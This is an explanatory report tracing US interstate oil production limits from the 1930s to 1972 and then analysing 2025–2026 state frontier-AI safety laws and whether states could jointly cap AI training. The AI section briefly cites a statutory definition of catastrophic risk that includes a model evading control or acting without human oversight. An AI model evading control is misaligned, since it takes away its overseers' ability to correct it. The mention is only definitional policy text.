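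The threat was also too slow to change the incentives in Illinois. At a dollar a barrel, the state's excess in September 1939 was worth about $36 million a year. A federal law might eventually have ended that income, but only after Congress had passed it, the new office had investigated and the courts had ruled, so producers had reason to pump as much as they could in the meantime.

The states that limited output also did not want the federal government to withdraw. They relied on its forecasts and on the Connally Act. Phillips noted that many opponents of federal involvement had "shuddered recently" at the possibility of the act lapsing. A shared interest in the price of oil explains the states' cooperation better than fear of federal control, although that fear may have made them more careful to act through separate state orders.

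### Wartime direction

During the war, the problem changed from a surplus of oil to shortages where it was needed. In late 1941 the country could produce over a million barrels a day more than it was using, according to the IOGCC, which credits the Compact Commission's conservation work. State production limits probably contributed more, because they kept working wells below capacity.

Roosevelt made Ickes petroleum coordinator for national defence in May 1941, and in December 1942 put him in charge of a new agency, the Petroleum Administration for War. Each month the federal government told the states how much oil it needed from them. State regulators then issued orders dividing that amount among fields and wells, much as they had done with the Bureau forecast. The federal figures now had more influence, partly because the government also controlled the steel that producers needed for new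 wells.

Getting the oil to refineries was often harder than producing it. German submarines threatened tankers leaving the Gulf of Mexico, so eleven oil companies joined to build the Big Inch, a 1,476-mile pipeline from East Texas to the Northeast. They finished it in August 1943, after less than a year of construction, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission.

The Compact Commission turned to war work as well, and its chairman, Governor Leon Phillips of Oklahoma, said it was cooperating with the states, the federal government and the industry. Cooperation was much easier than in 1939. The government wanted nearly all the oil the fields could safely produce and deliver, so a state no longer had to give up sales to support the price for everyone else.

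## 1945 to today: How states shared the cuts, and whether they colluded

By the 1950s American wells could again produce far more oil than refineries would buy, and regulators had to decide which wells would cut output. Texas could cut the most. Before 1950, the states that limited output to market demand produced nearly two-thirds of the country's oil, and Texas had more than half of those states' capacity. Justice Department staff gave these figures in a memorandum that the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce printed in 1967. They called Texas output the "national balance wheel". In other words, Texas was a balancing state, one that raises or cuts its own output to keep the whole market in balance.

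Economists have since questioned how much of the balancing Texas really did. There is also a longer dispute about whether the states were colluding.

### Producing days and exempt wells

As in the 1930s, the Railroad Commission lowered output by limiting producing days. Each month it announced the number of days, and a well could produce that many times its daily allowance. The allowance depended largely on the well's depth and acreage. With an allowance of 100 barrels and nine producing days, a well could produce 900 barrels in the month, and its owner could spread that output over the whole month. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Kingwood Oil Co. et al. v. Loehr et al* (1953), the custom in at least one field was to pump every day and keep the month's total within the limit. This well would then average 29 barrels a day over a 31-day month.

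In March 1958 the Texas Railroad Commission cut producing days from eleven to nine, the lowest it had ever set. The state's independent producers, companies that mostly sold their crude to others, had asked for the cut. TIME reported that it would reduce the flow from Texas's 182,000 wells by 513,814 barrels a day, more than Illinois had been producing in the spring of 1940. Gasoline stocks were at a record high, and some refiners in Oklahoma and Texas had already lowered the price they paid for crude.

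The table shows how the Texas limit changed. The entries from 1967 on come from the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*.

| Date | Texas limit |
|---|---|
| February 1958 | 11 producing days |
| March 1958 | 9 producing days |
| Early 1960s | Usually 8 or 9 producing days a month |
| July 1967 | 3,166,000 barrels a day, then a record |
| April 1972 | 100 percent of the daily allowances, except in East Texas |
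| November 1976 | 99 percent |

In a nine-day month, Texas produced more than 29 percent of what it could, because many low-output wells were exempt and pumped every day. New fields also had special limits, intended to reward exploration. In 1966 the Railroad Commission extended these limits from 18 months to 24, and let a field keep them until it had eleven wells instead of six.

The exemptions concentrated each cut on the remaining wells. Suppose national demand stays at 7 million barrels a day while supply from outside Texas grows. The numbers are invented and are in millions of barrels a day.

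| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| National demand | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Supply from imports and other states | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Left for Texas | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Output of exempt Texas wells | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Left for other Texas wells, which could produce 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Producing days in a 30-day month | 15 | About 12 |

Supply from outside Texas has grown by less than 10 percent, but the Texas wells without an exemption lose 22 percent of their output. These were usually the wells that could produce oil most cheaply.

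Courts made it hard to change how the cuts were shared. According to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1940-1959*, a Texas appeals court ruled in 1946 that the Commission could not set a small tract's output limit so low that a well there stopped being reasonably profitable. Owners of small tracts could therefore expect to recover the cost of even an expensive well. In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a formula for one gas field that divided a third of the output by wells and two-thirds by acreage, which strongly favoured small tracts. But in 1964 the court let a similar formula stand in another field, where it had been in effect for four years and operators had spent large sums relying on it.

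### Supply that Texas did not control

Texas could hold back its own wells, but it could not control who made the sales it gave up. By 1967 thirty states belonged to the compact, but only seven had laws that let them limit output to market demand, and not all seven used them. Production was growing in states without such limits, and their pipelines increasingly reached the same refineries. Drilling off the Gulf Coast was also opening large fields in federal waters. Producers were extracting more liquids from natural gas as well, and state limits on crude did not apply to those liquids.

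Justice Department staff wrote that all this led Texas producers to ask whether they alone should bear the cost of stabilising the market. They were closing more and more of their most profitable wells to make room for other producers' oil.

Imports were the largest new threat. Before 1950, except during the war, they had made up only around 5 percent of the country's oil supply. Then cheap oil from new fields in Venezuela and the Middle East began to arrive in large amounts. In 1955 a cabinet committee recommended that the government consider limits if crude imports rose well above their 1954 share, which was just under 10 percent. Federal officials first asked companies to limit imports voluntarily. In 1957 they gave each importer a voluntary quota, and soon restricted government oil purchases to companies that complied.

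On March 10, 1959, President Eisenhower made the import quotas mandatory. The government divided the permitted imports among refiners on a scale that favoured the smaller ones. A refiner could not sell its imported oil for cash but could exchange it for domestic oil. A refinery in Kansas, for example, could trade its share of cheap foreign crude to a coastal refinery for American crude, so inland companies benefited too.

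The states could not have imposed these import quotas themselves, although the 1932 draft compact had envisaged federal ones. The quotas stopped foreign producers from filling the gap left by state limits. Like the Connally Act, however, they did not restrain an American state that wanted to produce more.

The official reason for the import quotas was national security. If American producers lost their market, the country might lack the capacity to replace foreign oil in a war. This argument had some merit. In April 1967 Governor Paul Johnson of Mississippi, who chaired the Compact Commission, told Congress that the states had about 3 million barrels a day of spare capacity. Within three months a war in the Middle East had disrupted supplies, and the Railroad Commission held an emergency conference with oil executives and raised the Texas allowable to its record level. Johnson credited conservation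 programmes for the spare capacity but, as in the Second World War, it came mainly from the states' limits on output, so consumers had paid for it through higher prices.

### The Attorney General's reports

In 1955, Congress began requiring the Attorney General to report every year on Article V, the compact's disclaimer of price fixing. The Attorney General issued reports each year from 1956 to 1959, but not again until 1963, followed by reports in 1964 and 1965.

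The Justice Department's next report was late. In April 1967, Representative Torbert Macdonald, who chaired the subcommittee considering the compact's renewal, said he would find it difficult to extend an agreement whose reporting requirement the department was ignoring. The department wanted to report only once every four years. It said the system barely changed from year to year, proper reports strained its small staff, and it might have to report on practices while it was investigating them. Its report reached Congress on August 15, about two weeks before the consent expired.

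In the report, Attorney General Ramsey Clark wrote that "no evidence has appeared" that the states had colluded, and that their decisions on output continued to differ. The main states limited production under their own laws and "independently of the Compact". The Connally Act helped to enforce those limits. Through the Act, Congress had also in effect consented to limits that interfered with trade between states, which it had not done through the compact.

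The staff memorandum attached to the report gives some reasons to believe Clark. The oil states sold to different buyers, were at different stages of development and wanted larger shares of the market, so they would have found it hard to agree on joint cuts. The section on "Interstate Action" takes up less than two pages of the 87-page memorandum, and describes the compact organisation as mainly a forum for discussing conservation. The organisation also told the federal government the states' views on imports and offshore drilling, and helped to collect statistics. At the April hearing, the Compact Commission's lawyer, Richard Byrd, had told Macdonald that the commission had "nothing whatsoever" to do with setting the states' quotas.

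But Congress had asked a narrow question. The compact could still pass the test if Texas cut output under Texas law to support the price. The evidence was also limited. The staff called their memorandum a sketch, written "perhaps somewhat argumentatively", and warned against drawing final conclusions from it. The department struggled to produce a yearly report, so it had probably not searched every regulator's correspondence for signs of an agreement.

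The staff concluded in the report that the limits allowed "higher prices to be established than would normally prevail" without controls. Texas announced no target price, but its limits kept surplus oil from pushing the existing price down. Sometimes a state intervened more openly. In 1960, after a small refiner substantially cut the price it paid for Kansas crude, the Kansas regulator closed all 40 fields where the refiner was buying.

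The staff thought Texas could not simply dictate a higher price. It would have had to close fields for longer than its economy or politics could withstand, and the federal government might have intervened. But suspending the ban on hot oil was a poor remedy for a moderate price increase because it would have disrupted the whole industry. No president had used it.

The companies that bought most of the oil had a tax incentive to tolerate high prices. Nearly two-thirds of American crude came from integrated companies, which also owned refineries and pipelines. Producers could deduct 27.5 percent of the value of their oil from taxable income, up to half the net income from the property. A company that supplied much of its own crude could therefore reduce its taxes by taking more of its profit at the well and less at the refinery, so it had less reason than an ordinary buyer to demand cheaper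 crude. State limits were not the only cause of stable prices, but without them the companies would have found it much harder to keep the price up.

The staff suggested relaxing some controls and relying more on competition. They accepted that the country needed spare capacity but doubted that the extra money consumers paid still encouraged much exploration.

### Libecap's case for a cartel

The economist Gary Libecap described the same system as a government-sponsored cartel that fixed crude prices in interstate markets from 1933 to 1972. In *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (Libecap, 1989), he compared the Bureau of Mines' demand and production figures with the prices major buyers posted. Prices were more volatile from 1913 to 1933 than afterwards, and Libecap concluded that the states had raised and stabilised them more successfully than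 private companies had on their own.

One objection is that the earlier period may have had larger discoveries. Libecap replied that there were large ones later too. Known American reserves rose by over 36 percent between 1938 and 1939 and by almost 32 percent between 1969 and 1970, and neither increase caused a lasting collapse in price. The first example is fairly persuasive, although it took the 1939 shutdown to reverse a price cut. The second is weak because the increase came from the discovery of oil on Alaska's North Slope, which had no pipeline to carry it to market until 1977.

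Libecap also tested whether Texas acted as the balancing state. To compare large and small states fairly, he measured how much each state's output fluctuated relative to its average, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average).

In an invented example, suppose Texas produces an average of 3 million barrels a day and the other states together produce 2 million. Demand is 5.5 million in half the months and 4.5 million in the rest. The table shows two ways of meeting it.

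| | Texas output, millions of barrels a day | Texas variation | Other states' output | Other states' variation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Texas makes every adjustment | 3.5 or 2.5 | 16.7% | 2.0 | 0% |
| All states adjust in proportion | 3.3 or 2.7 | 10% | 2.2 or 1.8 | 10% |

Libecap found that the states shared the adjustments. If Texas had done all the balancing, its output would have fluctuated much more than the other states' output. He also tested for cointegration, a stable relationship between series that may each drift over time. A method that the economist James Griffin had used to study OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, also pointed to market sharing among the states.

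Libecap attributed this to politics. A Texas commissioner who made every cut would have imposed the losses on Texas producers, workers and taxpayers, while producers in other states benefited from the higher price. The other large oil states also had much to lose. In 1967 Representative Boggs said that oil and gas brought Louisiana over $1 million a day in taxes and fees, more than half of the state's revenue, and provided one in seven jobs covered by its employment security law. Officials in such a state had little reason to accept a large cut so that Texas could make a small one.

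Politics also affected which producers pumped the oil. Libecap found that the states shifted output from low-cost producers to high-cost ones. Suppose one well can produce oil for 50 cents a barrel and another for $2. If the regulator lets the second produce 10,000 barrels that the first could have supplied, the same oil costs $15,000 more to produce. A cartel trying to maximise its members' total profit would avoid that extra cost, but an elected commission might accept it, because the owners of expensive wells also vote and closing their wells might lose the remaining oil.

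The states protected the dollar price of oil rather than its real value. If a barrel sells for $3 while other prices rise by 20 percent, it buys as much as $2.50 did before. Regulators could avoid a sudden fall in the posted price, which every producer would notice, without seeking increases that would anger motorists and attract attention in Washington.

Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, extended the argument by comparing Texas with Saudi Arabia, OPEC's largest producer. They concluded that Texas had only limited room to adjust its output to keep total production in line with a target price. Texas also reduced the combined profits of the states' producers by favouring high-cost ones. Coordination was harder for OPEC, but its members, particularly Saudi Arabia, still strongly influenced world prices. A group can therefore affect the price even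 if its largest member does not absorb every surplus.

### What the two accounts disagree about

Clark found no evidence of a joint decision, while Libecap showed that the states produced oil as if they were sharing a market. Both can be right about the main point, because the states could have produced this pattern by responding separately to the same information.

Suppose demand falls by 5 percent. Buyers lower their nominations by 5 percent in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana. Each regulator sees the lower nominations, reads the same Bureau forecast and cuts its own allowable by 5 percent. The states' shares stay the same and the price holds, although no regulator has spoken to another. Each may also know from experience that if it does not cut, the others will eventually stop cutting too, which can help keep them all cutting without an agreement.

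The output figures therefore cannot settle whether the states colluded, if collusion means reaching an understanding with one another. Proving that would take evidence such as a letter in which one regulator promised a cut in return for another's, or the record of a meeting that divided the market. The states openly made such an agreement in September 1931, but that was before the compact. Their regulators also exchanged orders and reassurances during the 1939 shutdown, but those letters do not show what happened in the 1950s and 1960s.

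The lack of a written agreement is not strong evidence against collusion. As Libecap points out, the states had two reasons to avoid discussing prices openly in the compact. They feared breaking antitrust law, and Texas did not want the Compact Commission to take over the work of its Railroad Commission.

*State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing* goes further than Libecap, arguing that there is "powerful evidence" for inferring that Texas colluded with Oklahoma and Louisiana. It also reports that Texas held 54.8 percent of American oil reserves in 1949–51 and 47.8 percent in 1961–63. These shares show that Texas could affect the price, but they also make a high price easier to explain without collusion, because a state with such a large share of the market may gain by cutting output on its own.

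The Compact Commission only helped state regulators meet and share information, though that may well have made it easier for them to match each other's cuts. Coleman (2021), in *State Energy Cartels*, calls the states a de facto cartel, which fits the economic evidence. But he overstates the Commission's role when he writes that OPEC was modelled on it and that it had played the same role as OPEC in the mid-twentieth century. OPEC's members, unlike the Commission, have negotiated production quotas with one another.

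The Justice Department staff and Libecap disagree about whether Texas was the national balance wheel. If it was, its output should have risen and fallen more than that of other states, but Libecap found that it did not. They may disagree partly because the staff were describing how Texas regulators, before setting the state's limit, considered oil stocks and supply across the country, while Libecap was measuring what happened to output.

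His test also measures fluctuations in output, not how much oil a state holds back on average. Suppose Texas could produce 5 million barrels a day but always produces 3 million, while every other state runs at full capacity. Texas would be providing all of the restraint even though its output never varied. Texas had only eight or nine producing days a month in the early 1960s, so it was clearly leaving much of its capacity idle. Growth also complicates the test, because a state whose output doubles over twenty years will show a high coefficient of variation even if it never adjusts to demand.

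Texas probably had a large part of the idle capacity, while other states with market-demand limits shared in many of the month-to-month changes. This burdened Texas less than balancing the whole market alone would have, but still more than its producers wanted.

### The end of the limits in 1972

The states could limit output to demand only while they had spare capacity, and by the early 1970s they had none. On March 16, 1972, the Railroad Commission set the market-demand factor at 100 percent, which let wells produce their full daily allowance every day of the month from April 1. Two weeks later it excluded the East Texas field from the increase while it considered how higher output would affect the field.

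Texas kept its daily allowances in force but stopped holding output below them to match demand. The Texas Observer (2008) reads the order as an admission that the state's wells had reached the limits of their capacity. With no extra oil to bring to market, Texas could no longer push prices down or replace lost imports as it had in 1967. When Arab producers cut their exports in late 1973, the state had almost no spare capacity.

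*Oil Allowable*, a Texas television news script, reported another monthly limit of 100 percent as all-out production entered its third year. In November 1976 the Railroad Commission lowered the limit to 99 percent. The cut removed only 7,500 barrels a day, and the chairman presented it as a message to Washington about the need to save energy and encourage drilling.

The states stopped withholding oil because refiners wanted all of it. Holdouts and the antitrust objections had little to do with the end of the limits. The compact continued, since it had never depended on them.

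### The Compact Commission since then

By 1967 the Compact Commission had six full-time employees and an office building Oklahoma had given it. The best evidence of its influence was in state legislation. Governor Johnson said that New York, Ohio, Idaho and Iowa had recently passed conservation laws almost identical to one its legal committee had drafted. Byrd told Congress that Kansas had just adopted compulsory unitization after a Commission study recommended changes to state laws. Legislatures may have wanted such laws anyway, but the similar wording suggests the Commission at least shaped what they passed.

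The Commission's resolutions came closer to dealing with prices, which Article V was supposed to keep out. At the 1967 hearing, Macdonald learned that the Commission had endorsed a method for the federal government to set natural gas prices by region. He asked whether Congress should remove Article V or the Commission should stop giving advice about prices. Byrd replied that the Commission wanted to clear a backlog of cases and had never argued for a particular price. But the month before, its executive committee had called for gas prices to reflect market value. The same resolution opposed any weakening of the oil import quotas, which helped keep the price of domestic crude up.

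These resolutions show how a body created to prevent waste could end up lobbying for its members' producers. According to testimony in 1978, the need for congressional consent helped the Commission's lawyer stop improper resolutions. Presumably he could warn the governors that a resolution on prices might endanger the next renewal. This gave the disclaimer some force inside the organisation, though no outside body enforced it.

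Congress did not oversee the compact reliably, however. It renewed its consent three months late in 1967. In June 1972 it approved a term that had begun the previous September, and in October 1976 one that had begun in September 1974. The last term ended on December 31, 1978, and Congress did not renew it. The Commission continued without current consent, as it had during the earlier gaps. This was easier for the Commission than it would have been for a body with binding powers, because the member states did not rely on it for authority to limit output.

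The compact's commission took its present name, the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, in 1991. In 2026 it is still an advisory organisation of oil and gas states, based in Oklahoma City. Governors represent their states, and officials and specialists meet to compare regulations. It also studies abandoned wells that have no solvent owner to plug them, and speaks for the states when federal rules affect oil and gas production.

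Some writers want the Compact Commission to do more. Coleman, for example, proposes that it and the Railroad Commission help slow drilling where producers burn off gas because they have no pipeline to carry it. By 2019 producers in the main shale fields of Texas and North Dakota were burning more gas than all of Colombia used. Preventing this waste fits the compact's purpose, but Article III's duty to stop wasteful burning refers to gas "from a natural gas well", and most of this gas comes from oil wells. States would therefore need to rely on the compact's broader wording or, more simply, on their own laws.

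Limiting oil output again would be harder today. In 2020, when demand collapsed during the pandemic, some producers asked the Railroad Commission to bring back production limits. The commissioners maintained that low prices would reduce output without an order. Phenomenal World argued that a revived system would also require the United States to join OPEC+, the alliance between OPEC and other exporters such as Russia, and coordinate its output with theirs. Texas produced about a quarter of the world's oil from 1931 to 1953, according to Coleman, but by 2021 no country produced more than about an eighth.

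## 2025 and 2026: State AI laws and the legal room for a joint limit on training

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws aimed at companies that train the most capable AI models. The laws require these companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not limit how much training a company may do or how quickly. The three laws share much of their wording, but they do not form a compact or commit the states to one another.

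### Whom the laws cover and what they require

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian law in a database of AI legislation.

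Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those that trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller companies that train frontier models must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model.

A large developer must publish a plan explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

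The company must then follow its own plan. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a plan says the company will stop training a model that shows a certain dangerous ability, the state could penalise the company for continuing. But the company chooses what to promise and can drop the promise later if it publishes the new plan and its reasons within 30 days.

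The table shows the main differences.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Filing required before developing a model | No | From 2027 | From 2027 |
| State duties that federal rules can satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, safety plans and audits |

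In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release.

New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois requirements for safety plans and audits start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company and must get access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. But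 the auditor checks whether the company met its legal duties, which include following its own plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass.

New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law requires the regulator to approve a training run, so the filing requirement is not a licence. An earlier Senate version of the Illinois bill set the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day, a negligible sum for a company of this size.

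### How the states make room for federal rules

Each law has a clause that lets a company meet some state duties by following federal rules instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains the steps. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own rules. The company then declares that it will follow the designated document. If the company later violates that document, it also violates state law.

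The Illinois clause covers more duties but is harder to satisfy, because a federal rule must require both incident reporting and independent audits to qualify. A rule that required only incident reporting might qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. New York's clause also requires companies that use it to send the state copies of their federal incident reports.

The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make a court less likely to find the state laws impliedly preempted, meaning displaced because they conflict with a federal law, even though Congress did not expressly say so. The clauses would not help if Congress expressly overrode the state laws.

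Here the states offer to help enforce federal standards that do not yet exist, whereas under the Connally Act the federal government helped enforce whatever limit an oil state had chosen.

### No limit on training

The threshold in the three laws determines which companies have to publish and report, but it does not set an allowable. A company that met every duty in the laws could still train a model with 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the threshold, and start a larger one the next day.

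*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding bills had failed, while those close to what companies already did had become law. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and placed duties on the companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan left out the shutdown rule. Legislators in California and New York also removed requirements for outside evaluation before their bills became law.

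The Michigan bill would require outside audits, while a Massachusetts bill would leave them optional. According to CSIS, the Michigan bill was not close to passing, and both bills have the same light-touch structure as the laws already in force.

The existing laws would also do little to help officials enforce a cap. The reports companies must publish for each model include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of computing power used to train it. A state would need that figure to enforce a cap, and probably a way to check it.

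### Shared wording is not a compact

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as a common regulatory template. New York's 2026 amendment repealed the version signed in December 2025 and replaced it with text that closely follows California's, including whole definitions. Illinois then copied much of the same text.

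Legislators can exchange drafts, meet regularly and introduce the same bill in several states, so that a company gets fairly similar rules wherever it operates. But none of this obliges a state to keep its law. If New York repealed the RAISE Act next year, California would have no legal grounds to object. A compact, which each member state enacts as law, can bind the states to its terms until they leave or end it.

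People also use the word "compact" more loosely. The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* calls for strong federal standards that preserve state authority. That would divide regulation between Washington and the states, rather than have states agree on a limit with one another.

### When a compact needs the consent of Congress

The Constitution forbids states from entering into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has read this clause much more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover almost any arrangement between two states.

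*Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893) concerned a boundary that both states had adopted in 1803 after a joint survey. Virginia later asked the Court to set it aside, partly because Congress had never formally consented. The Court held that Congress had consented by implication, since it had used the line for years in drawing federal districts. It also held that the Compact Clause requires consent only for agreements that increase the states' political power in a way that may interfere with federal supremacy, so two states could agree to drain a swamp on their border without asking Congress.

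The Court applied this test to a standing commission in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). A group of states had set up the commission to make their business taxes more uniform. It could propose regulations and audit companies for states that asked it to. Congress had never consented to the compact, so U.S. Steel and other companies argued that it was invalid.

The Court upheld the compact for three main reasons: the members gained no powers that they lacked on their own, they handed no sovereign power to the commission because each could reject its proposed rules, and any state could withdraw at any time. The Court also held that a compact must be judged by the power it could give the states, whether or not they have used it. A commission with strong powers could therefore fail the test before it issued any orders.

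Consent also matters because it can turn an agreement between states into federal law. The Court held in *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981) that this happens when Congress consents to an agreement on a subject it could legislate on itself. Federal courts then have the final word on what the agreement means, and a member state cannot escape it by passing a conflicting law. The case concerned a prisoner in Pennsylvania who was contesting his transfer to New Jersey under an agreement between states on handling prisoners who face charges elsewhere. Congress had consented to that agreement in advance, in a 1934 act that let states make agreements for preventing crime.

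Congress can attach conditions or an expiry date to its consent to an interstate agreement, as it did with the oil compact, and can later pass a law that overrides the agreement. Consent also doesn't add duties that the states left out. The oil compact contained no quotas, and Congress's consent in 1935 gave it federal standing without adding any.

### Parallel laws

Suppose California, New York and Illinois each forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations until a state regulator is satisfied that a company can control the resulting model. Each passes its own law and enforces it alone.

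States that passed similar limits on training would probably not need Congress's consent. The closest precedent is *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), which concerned similar Massachusetts and Connecticut laws that let banks from elsewhere in New England buy local ones. The Supreme Court doubted that the two states had made a compact, because they had created no joint body, neither law depended on the other state's action, and each state could repeal its law at any time.

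Legislators might want assurance that their state would not be acting alone. Illinois could provide that its cap takes effect only once California and New York have adopted the same one. That would look more like an agreement between the states, and a company would make that argument in court. The law would probably still pass the test in *U.S. Steel*, because Illinois would be using only its own powers and could repeal the law at any time.

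The greater legal risk for parallel laws is that courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against interstate trade or burdens it excessively, even if Congress has not legislated on the subject. A cap on training inside California is easier to defend than one that reaches a data centre in Texas. But if California capped only local training, a company could train its model in Texas and sell it in California.

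California could instead bar the sale of models trained above the cap. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. The ruling would help California defend a ban on selling models, but the justices disagreed about how to weigh the burden on out-of-state producers. A federal government that wanted faster AI development would also probably side with a company challenging the ban.

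### A commission that sets limits

Suppose the three states create a commission that sets a yearly limit on training, divides it among companies and requires the states to enforce its decisions. A state could leave only after giving five years' notice.

This arrangement lacks two of the features that saved the Multistate Tax Commission. The states would be handing over power, since California would have to enforce a ceiling it had voted against, and they would not be free to leave. The remaining question is whether they would gain a power that each lacks on its own. Each state could perhaps cap training within its borders, but the states would have to act together to decide how much training the leading companies do in total and how much each company is allowed.

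The ceiling could also affect matters that the federal government considers its responsibility, including military uses of AI and competition with China, so a court would probably require Congress's consent. The Supreme Court has never struck down an interstate compact for lacking consent, so it is unclear exactly which compacts need it. But the companies would have strong reasons to sue, and a commission would struggle to make them stop an expensive training run while its authority was in doubt.

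A commission that could only recommend a ceiling would be much safer legally, because each state could reject its advice, as in *U.S. Steel*. By this test, the oil compact might not have needed congressional consent either.

Congress's consent would make the binding commission lawful and give its ceiling the force of federal law in the member states. If Congress also clearly authorised the states to restrict trade in models trained above the ceiling, the objection about interstate commerce would no longer apply.

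### What Washington has done about state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order required the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

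The order did not repeal any state law, and a president cannot do so alone, as opponents and supporters of preemption largely agree. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, says the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026, thinks the Constitution firmly supports federal oversight of AI, but calls Congress "the only branch with the authority for broad preemption".

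Agencies were slow to carry out the order. The Justice Department formed its task force in January. By late June, more than three months after the deadline, the Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

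Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a ruling on whether the law is valid. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over that act, which is broader than the frontier laws. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Within days the court blocked enforcement. In May the governor signed a weaker replacement, before any court had decided whether the original was valid. A state that capped training could expect a similar suit.

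Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

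The draft would have barred state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. A cap on training is probably the clearest example of such regulation. States could have kept generally applicable laws and rules on how people use AI products, but neither is a good way to limit training.

The draft did not advance in that form. On July 23 its sponsors and others introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill would set national rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

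The new bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. A cap on training does not obviously fall under any of these. The bill could therefore stop Michigan from copying the Illinois audit rule but leave the state free to limit training. Courts might read the bar more broadly, especially if a state allowed training only after a developer passed an audit.

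On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would displace weaker state rules but leave stricter ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the bill was being rewritten along these lines and that Democrats would control the House from January. The bill had not become law by early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the current Congress ends without passing it.

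The administration has also made voluntary arrangements with AI companies. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

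The accord is a voluntary commitment rather than a statute, so it does not displace state law or count as consent to a compact, which only Congress can give. Its main effect on the states may be political, since companies can now tell legislators that they already have outside auditors.

### Whether Congress would consent to a limit

Congress usually consents to a compact through a law or joint resolution, which both houses must pass and the president can veto. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Members who share that aim have no reason to give a group of states power over training, because they don't want any state to have it. Members who want a limit might prefer a national one, which would also cover states outside a compact.

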